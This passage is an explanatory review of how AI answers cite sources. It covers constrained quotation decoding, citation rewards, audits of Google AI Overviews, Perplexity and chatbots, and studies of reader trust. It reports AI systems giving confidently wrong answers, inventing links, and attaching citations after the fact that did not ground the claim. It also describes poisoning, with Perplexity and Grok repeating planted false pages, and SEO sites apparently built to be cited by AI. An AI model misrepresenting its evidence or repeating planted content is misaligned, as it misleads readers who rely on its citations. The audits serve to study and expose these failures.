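Quotations can be held to a stricter rule than other citations, because their words should match the source exactly. A model that writes quotations itself can invent the wording. *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Signé, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that in technical subjects, fewer than 40% of the quotations from some earlier methods matched the source exactly. The paper's method, CHyD, is meant for uses such as aircraft maintenance, where a mechanic must follow the exact wording of an approved manual.

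In CHyD, the model writes freely until it produces an opening square bracket. From then on, the software allows only tokens that continue an unbroken run of text from one of the passages, or a closing bracket. If $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of tokens that would continue such a run and $l(v)$ is the model's score for token $v$, the new score is

$$l'(v)=\begin{cases}l(v) & \text{if } v\in\mathcal{F}\text{ or }v\text{ is the closing bracket}\\ -\infty & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

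A score of minus infinity means a probability of zero, so if all the passages gave 1866 for the Seljuk Empire, the model could not put 1037 in a quotation. It could still write 1037 outside the brackets, or quote a true phrase in a misleading sentence. When several quotations are possible, the model's weights also influence which one it uses. Signé and colleagues found that the constraint made answers somewhat less fluent.

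*Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) tested systems that cite particular snippets, either by adding citations after writing or by restricting what the model can generate. Both found the right evidence more often than simple instructions did, but the snippets they chose matched the claims' meaning less closely. *GenProve* (2026) has the model label each citation as a quotation, a compression or an inference. These labels would help a reader decide how carefully to check each citation, though the model may assign the wrong one.

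Developers can also reward good citations in training, but most of these rewards measure whether the cited text supports the claim. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), 60% of the citation reward depends on this support and 40% on format. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) rewards a search agent for correct citations that connect into a chain leading to the answer. Such rewards discourage unsupported claims but can't discourage post-rationalization, because a well-chosen citation added afterward earns the same reward as one the model used to produce the answer.

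Khan and Bhuyan propose a training penalty based on their own test. Software would plant words from the model's answer in an uncited passage and lower the reward if the citation moved there. This targets influence more directly, but a model could learn only to ignore fragments at the end of a passage, so the position and form of the planted words would have to vary.

Wallat and colleagues suggest that a model answering from memory should cite itself or leave out the citation. That would be more honest than citing a passage it didn't use, but the model would need to distinguish answers it recalled from answers it read, and no detector can yet do this reliably. Systems such as LMLM and KARLA avoid this problem for the values they look up, because the lookup log records the source and they don't rely on a citation written by the model.

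## Cited answers in use: audits, unreliable sources and readers' trust

Researchers in a laboratory can test whether a model used a passage by planting words in it or changing a date, then running the model again. Auditors of a commercial search tool usually can't do this, but they can ask it questions, open the pages it cites and check whether those pages support the answer. This doesn't show whether the model used the pages, but most readers want to know whether the answer is supported.

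### Google's AI Overviews

Google's Gemini model writes AI Overviews, the summaries with links to web pages that appear above ordinary search results. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) found that about one in nine of the overviews' claims lacks support. Between 13 March and 21 April 2026, their software entered 55,393 trending queries into Google. Overviews appeared for 7,583 of these queries and cited a median of eight pages each.

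A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split each overview into single claims and compared every claim with the text of all the pages that the overview cited. It gave one of five verdicts:

| Verdict | Share of 98,020 claims (%) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 84.61 | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for *Sinners*, as a cited page confirms |
| Vague | 4.36 | The 2026 Oscars end around 10:30 p.m., but the pages give only the start time and the usual length |
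| Ambiguous | 1.39 | *Good Grief* dates from 2024, but one page gives 2023 and another 2024 |
| Incorrect | 2.66 | Artemis II orbits the Moon, but a cited page describes a flyby |
| Omitted | 6.98 | AXS sells tickets for the Coachella festival, but no cited page mentions AXS |

The last three verdicts apply to 11.03% of the claims. Two people reviewed a sample of 100 verdicts and agreed with 98. The true rate may be lower, because the software did not read pages on social media and video sites, which received 14% of the citations. If those pages supported every incorrect or omitted claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts also caused false alarms, because the temperatures on a page had often changed by the time the software fetched it.

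About 42% of the overviews had no unsupported claims, while in 2.7% more than half of the claims were unsupported. Two-thirds of the queries were about sport or entertainment, so the average may not apply to other kinds of search.

Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, got much worse results for health. In September 2026 they sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, a benchmark of realistic health conversations, and received overviews for 96.4% of them. In one, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview told the parent to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended. The two audits differ in several ways:

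| | Xu and colleagues | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Trending searches | Health questions, often long |
| What they judged | Single claims, about 13 per overview | Statements, about 7 per overview |
| What they compared it with | All pages cited in the overview | Pages cited for that statement |
| Judge | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | HallOumi, a model trained to check claims |
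| Share with support | 89.0% | 47.1%, or an estimated 56.7% after correcting for the judge's errors |

The subject alone can't explain the gap, because health had the highest share of supported claims in the earlier audit, at 94.8% (though from only 74 overviews). Agnoli and colleagues suggest that their questions were harder and their judge, HallOumi, was stricter. The difficulty of the questions seems to matter little, since HallOumi classified 52.2% of statements as supported on the simplest questions and 46.3% on the most complex. The judge's strictness matters more. On a sample of 100 statements, HallOumi classified 54% as supported, while human coders classified 67% as supported.

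The other differences probably contribute too. If a sentence contains three facts and the cited page supports two, an audit of single claims records two successes and one failure, while an audit of whole statements records only a failure. A page that the overview cites for one sentence can also support a claim in another. The health audit is the more realistic test for a reader who clicks the link beside a sentence, but the audit of single claims is more informative about whether the overview as a whole has a basis in its sources.

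A further 20.8% of the statements in the health overviews were factual claims with no citation. Of the overviews for low-risk questions, 6.4% had no citations, compared with 17.6% of those for high-risk questions, such as possible emergencies.

### Support without accuracy

Agnoli and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 grade the overviews against criteria that physicians had written for each question. The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. For 2,065 of the questions, the physicians had named a false or harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews contained at least one such claim.

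The share of an overview's statements that were supported had almost no correlation (0.01) with its score for accuracy and completeness. Overviews scored about the same without citations (40.4%) as with them (39.2%). The researchers suggest this may be because Gemini answers mainly from its weights, or because it writes the answer first and looks for matching pages afterwards. They add that the pages themselves may be out of date or disagree with medical consensus.

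The result is weaker evidence about how Gemini works than it seems. Most of the accuracy points the overviews lost were for missing content, and checking an overview's statements can't detect what it left out. Errors by HallOumi would also weaken any real correlation. The uncited overviews answered longer and riskier questions, so the comparison with them isn't like for like. To separate the effects, researchers would need to run Gemini on the same questions with and without search, as Agnoli and colleagues point out.

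### Chatbots that search the web

Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in March 2025, tested whether eight AI search tools could identify the source of a news excerpt. Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar, at the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave every tool an excerpt from each article, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. An ordinary Google search for any of these excerpts returned the original among the first three results.

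The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, according to Search Engine Land. Perplexity had the lowest error rate, at 37%, and Grok 3 had the highest, at 94%. More than half of the responses from Gemini and Grok 3 contained invented or broken links. The paid versions gave confidently wrong answers more often than the free ones.

Some of the publishers blocked the tools' web crawlers, so a tool that respected the block might have been unable to find the article. The tools could have declined to answer, but they rarely did. Some tools also cited copies of an article on other sites instead of the original. A BBC/EBU toolkit for evaluating news assistants lists the same error, along with invented links and sources that readers can't easily open.

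Broken links seem to have been a much smaller problem in a September 2026 audit of Perplexity, although it used different questions and models. The company Haus Research published it as "A third of Perplexity's citations don't contain the number they're cited for", and TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, gives a detailed account. Haus asked two Perplexity models 310 questions about 210 technology companies, such as when a company was founded or how much its cheapest plan costs. Software checked each cited sentence that contained a number, and passed it if at least one of its numbers appeared on the cited page.

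Of the 1,826 citations, 34.7% failed. Dead links accounted for only 1.3%. Many of the other failures were paywalled pages, which made up one in six of the addresses cited by the cheaper model. When a page opened, it contained none of the numbers 16.1% of the time. The more expensive model did no better than the cheaper one.

Perplexity often attaches several citations to one claim. When Haus counted a claim as a failure only if all of its citations failed, the failure rate dropped from 34.7% to 14.4%. The lower rate is the better estimate of how many claims had no usable source, but a reader who clicks only one link faces the higher rate.

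The test could err in both directions. A page passed even if the right number appeared only in an unrelated sentence. But the software didn't run JavaScript, which many pages use to load part of their content, so it could have missed numbers that a person would see. In one failure, a model said Vercel's cheapest paid plan was $20 a month, but the page it cited didn't contain that price. Haus thought the price was probably right.

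Other failures are harder to attribute to the software. When asked where companies had their headquarters, both models gave street addresses and postcodes and cited Wikipedia articles. Haus examined several of these articles and found no such details. Haus suggests that the model produces the claim and the citation together, without deriving either from the page. But some answers mentioned several sources and cited only Wikipedia, so the address may have come from another page the model had retrieved.

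BroBible's *Study* describes an audit that also covered deep-research agents, which search at length and write long reports. These agents cited sources more thoroughly than ordinary AI search tools and were less overconfident, but large fractions of their claims still lacked support. More sources or longer answers did not reliably improve accuracy.

### Faithful citations to bad sources

*Learning to Generate Answers with Citations via Factual Consistency Models* (2024), which presents a way to train models to cite better, warns that a correctly cited passage can still be false or misleading, and that the citation may make readers trust it too much.

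Some entries are out of date. Lewis and colleagues asked their RAG system about the leaders of 2018 but gave it the 2016 edition of Wikipedia. Each outdated answer could have come with a faithful citation. A date on the entry would have helped a reader notice the problem.

Others exist mainly to attract search engines and AI models. Trellner Research's *Three sites made 215,128 "best software" pages for AI. Perplexity cites them* (2026) examined the sources of Perplexity's product recommendations. Trellner asked two models for the five best products in each of 380 software categories and got 7,534 citations, 59.8% of which led to sites outside the 100,000 most popular on the web. An unpopular site can still be reliable, especially on a narrow subject such as software for museum collections, so this figure alone is weak evidence about quality.

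The third most cited site was the blog of Guideflow, a company that sells interactive product demonstrations. Perplexity cited it 194 times, more often than it cited the research firm Gartner, although Guideflow didn't compete in any of the 380 categories. Three other sites together had 215,128 automatically generated buying guides, and two of them had titled their homepages "Facts & Grounding Page". Grounding is the industry's term for giving a model documents to base its answer on, so the title seems to be meant for AI systems. One of the sites also sells market research and help with choosing vendors.

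Trellner Research thinks the three sites probably belong to one operation, because they share a page template and a pair of internet name servers. Two of them have guides to project estimation software that list the same top three products in the same order. A system that looks for agreement between sources could wrongly treat this as independent confirmation, the danger Gao and colleagues described in merging copies of one report.

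The three sites supplied 181 of Perplexity's citations, or 2.4% of the total. The AI Downside's *Perplexity Cites Its Sources. Two Audits Say the Sources Don’t Check Out* (2026) reported that this network was the third-largest source, but Trellner's own table puts Guideflow third, and the three sites combined would come fourth. Readers could find this mistake because they could open the original.

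There are also reasons for some caution about the audits. Trellner and Haus both tested Perplexity's models through an outside service, so their results may not apply to the app that most people use. They also published on the same day. Commenters online noticed that the two publishers' websites looked almost identical and suspected a coordinated attack on Perplexity, but didn't establish who was behind it or who would profit. Haus has released its questions, the cited web addresses and its verdicts, so others can test its findings without trusting the publisher.

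### Planted entries and defences

Someone who wants to change a system's answers can also write false pages, a practice known as poisoning the store. Ahrefs tried this with an invented paperweight maker, Xarumei, in *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*. Ahrefs sells search-marketing tools, so it has an interest in persuading companies to monitor AI assistants' answers about them.

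Before planting any false stories elsewhere, the experimenter asked several assistants 56 questions about the brand, Xarumei. Many of the questions referred to events that never happened, such as a jump in sales on Black Friday 2024. Two versions of ChatGPT answered 53 or 54 of the questions acceptably, often by replying that the event didn't exist. Perplexity failed about 40% of them, partly because it confused Xarumei with the phone maker Xiaomi.

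The experimenter then published made-up accounts of the company, including a Reddit interview with a founder who doesn't exist. According to PPC Land, Perplexity and Grok repeated the false founders, locations and production figures. These details show that both assistants were using the planted pages, but the pages don't explain all of the false answers, because both assistants had already made things up in the first round.

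An invented brand is also an easy target. It has no customers or press coverage, so few other pages could contradict the false ones. Changing what an assistant answers about Uganda's capital would be much harder, because thousands of pages name Kampala. Obscure people and small companies are more like Xarumei, because few pages describe them.

Experiments by Fayyaz and colleagues and by Jeripity Venkata suggest that planted text can mislead both the retriever and the generator, but the researchers presented the false text under conditions that favoured it. In a real search, it would also have to outrank many other pages.

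Operators can limit who may add entries, record where each one came from, and give more weight to sources with editors. Google's overviews already seem to do the last of these. In the audit by Xu and colleagues, social media and similar sites without strong editorial control received 14.2% of the overviews' citations but made up 49.9% of first-page links for the same searches.

The two Google audits largely agree about the quality of the sources when overviews are compared with the same search results. Xu and colleagues found that overviews cited more credible sites than the first page of results as a whole, but slightly less credible ones than the top five. Agnoli and colleagues likewise found that overviews cited slightly worse health pages than the top five. Together, the audits suggest that the sources Google chooses for overviews are better than its lower-ranked results but no better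 than the top few.

Better sources may not improve the answers much. The health audit scored cited pages on two sets of criteria for medical websites. Scores on the first set, which covers whether a qualified person or institution is responsible for the page, had a weak positive correlation with the quality of the overview (0.10). Scores on the second, which covers details such as named authors and dates, had an even weaker negative correlation (−0.05). Both sets measure how a page is presented and may not reflect whether its medical advice is correct.

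Provenance is more useful after someone has discovered a bad entry. If a hospital's system has logged the entries it used for each answer, staff can delete the false one and find the earlier answers that relied on it. They can't do this for a false belief in a model's weights, because nobody can delete it like an entry or has a list of the answers it affected. A company whose system searches the open web can't delete other people's pages, but it can stop the system from retrieving them.

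### What citations do to readers' trust

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether citations make people trust an answer more. The 303 participants, recruited online in March 2024, each asked a chatbot ten questions of their choice and rated their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. GPT-4 wrote the answers, which were at most three sentences long. Some participants saw no citations, some saw one, and others saw five.

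The researchers added the citations by searching Google for pages relevant to the finished answer. For some participants, they replaced these links with random ones from other people's questions. Each citation appeared as a number in brackets, and participants saw the web address only if they moved the mouse over it.

Answers with citations got significantly higher ratings than answers without them, even though the citations were not used to produce the answers. Answers with five citations were rated no higher than answers with one. The paper reports that random citations also raised trust, though less than relevant ones did. One of the statistical tests treats about 3,000 ratings as independent although each person gave about ten, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

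Participants moved the mouse over a citation for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one (9.8%), and 58% of those who saw citations never did so. Even 9.8% overstates how often people check sources, because these participants saw a source's address, which is much less than reading the page. Seeing the address can still be enough to notice that a source is irrelevant. When people had looked at random citations, their average trust was 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations. The difference was not statistically significant, so the random citations no longer measurably increased trust.

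Participants also gave lower ratings to the answers whose citations they checked. Ding and colleagues expected this, on the theory that people monitor what they distrust. The lower ratings could also result from what people saw when they checked, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

The study also can't show whether checking improves judgement, because the researchers didn't score the answers as right or wrong. Trusting an answer less is an improvement only if the answer is wrong. Researchers could give people a mixture of right and wrong answers, have half the people read the sources, and compare how well each group tells right answers from wrong ones. Some of the wrong answers should cite false sources that support them, since reading such a source carefully might make people more confident in the error.

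Ordinary users of search engines seem to check no more often. Agnoli and colleagues cite Pew Research Center findings that people rarely check AI Overviews against their sources. Xu and colleagues cite a randomized experiment in which overviews reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 38% without making users more satisfied. At least half of the pages that overviews cite carry advertising and earn money from visits, so fewer clicks could eventually leave overviews with fewer good pages to draw on.

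Occasional checks may also give false reassurance. If 11% of claims lack support, a reader who checks one random claim in each of six overviews has only an even chance of finding an unsupported one:

$$1-0.89^6\approx 0.50$$

A reader who checks one claim and finds support for it has therefore learned little about the rest.

### Errors that someone can check

Defenders of cited answers can reply that an error people can check is better than one they can't. A model that answers "Entebbe" from its weights gives the reader no source to check, whereas a citation to a colonial gazetteer shows how old the source is. This helps readers who follow the link. Whether citations help readers overall depends on how many follow the link and how much more the others trust the answer because of the citation.

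Suppose readers accept a share $a_0$ of wrong answers without citations. With citations they would accept a share $a_1$ if they never checked, but they check a share $c$ of those answers, and a share $d$ of their checks exposes the error. Citations then reduce the number of wrong answers that readers accept only if

$$a_1(1-cd)<a_0$$

If readers check 9.8% of answers, as in the experiment by Ding and colleagues, and every check exposes the error, then raising $a_1$ more than about 11% above $a_0$ would outweigh all the errors that readers catch. The experiment measured trust on a scale, not whether people accepted an answer, so it doesn't show whether real systems exceed this limit. The calculation also assumes that people check right and wrong answers equally often. If they are better at choosing the doubtful ones, acceptance can rise further before it outweighs the errors they catch.

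Retrieval can also help readers by reducing the number of wrong answers. In comparisons on the same questions, it often does, though by very different amounts. In tests by Feldman and colleagues, Wikipedia passages roughly doubled the score of the small model SmolLM2 on TriviaQA, while the 2023 version of ChatGPT gained only about two percentage points on ASQA. Retrieval improves accuracy less when a strong model can already answer correctly without it, so for well-known facts the case for showing sources depends more on whether people use them.

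Auditors check citations too. Haus could audit Perplexity sentence by sentence because Perplexity's models attach citations to particular sentences. Haus also tried GPT-4.1 with web search, which cited companies' own websites more often than Perplexity did (36.4% of citations, compared with 23.4%). But GPT-4.1 listed its sources at the end of the answer, so Haus couldn't match them to claims and left it out of the main test, TechFeed reports. A system that shows its evidence more clearly can therefore get worse publicity than one whose errors are harder to count. The audit still helps people who never click a link if it warns them about the product or leads the company to fix the problem.

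Readers can also lose the ability to check a citation. Haus looked up about 1,400 of the addresses that one Perplexity model had cited and found that the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, had never saved 25.1% of them. If one of those pages changes or closes, nobody can establish what it contained when the model cited it. Companies could avoid this by saving the retrieved passage with each answer for readers or auditors to check later.
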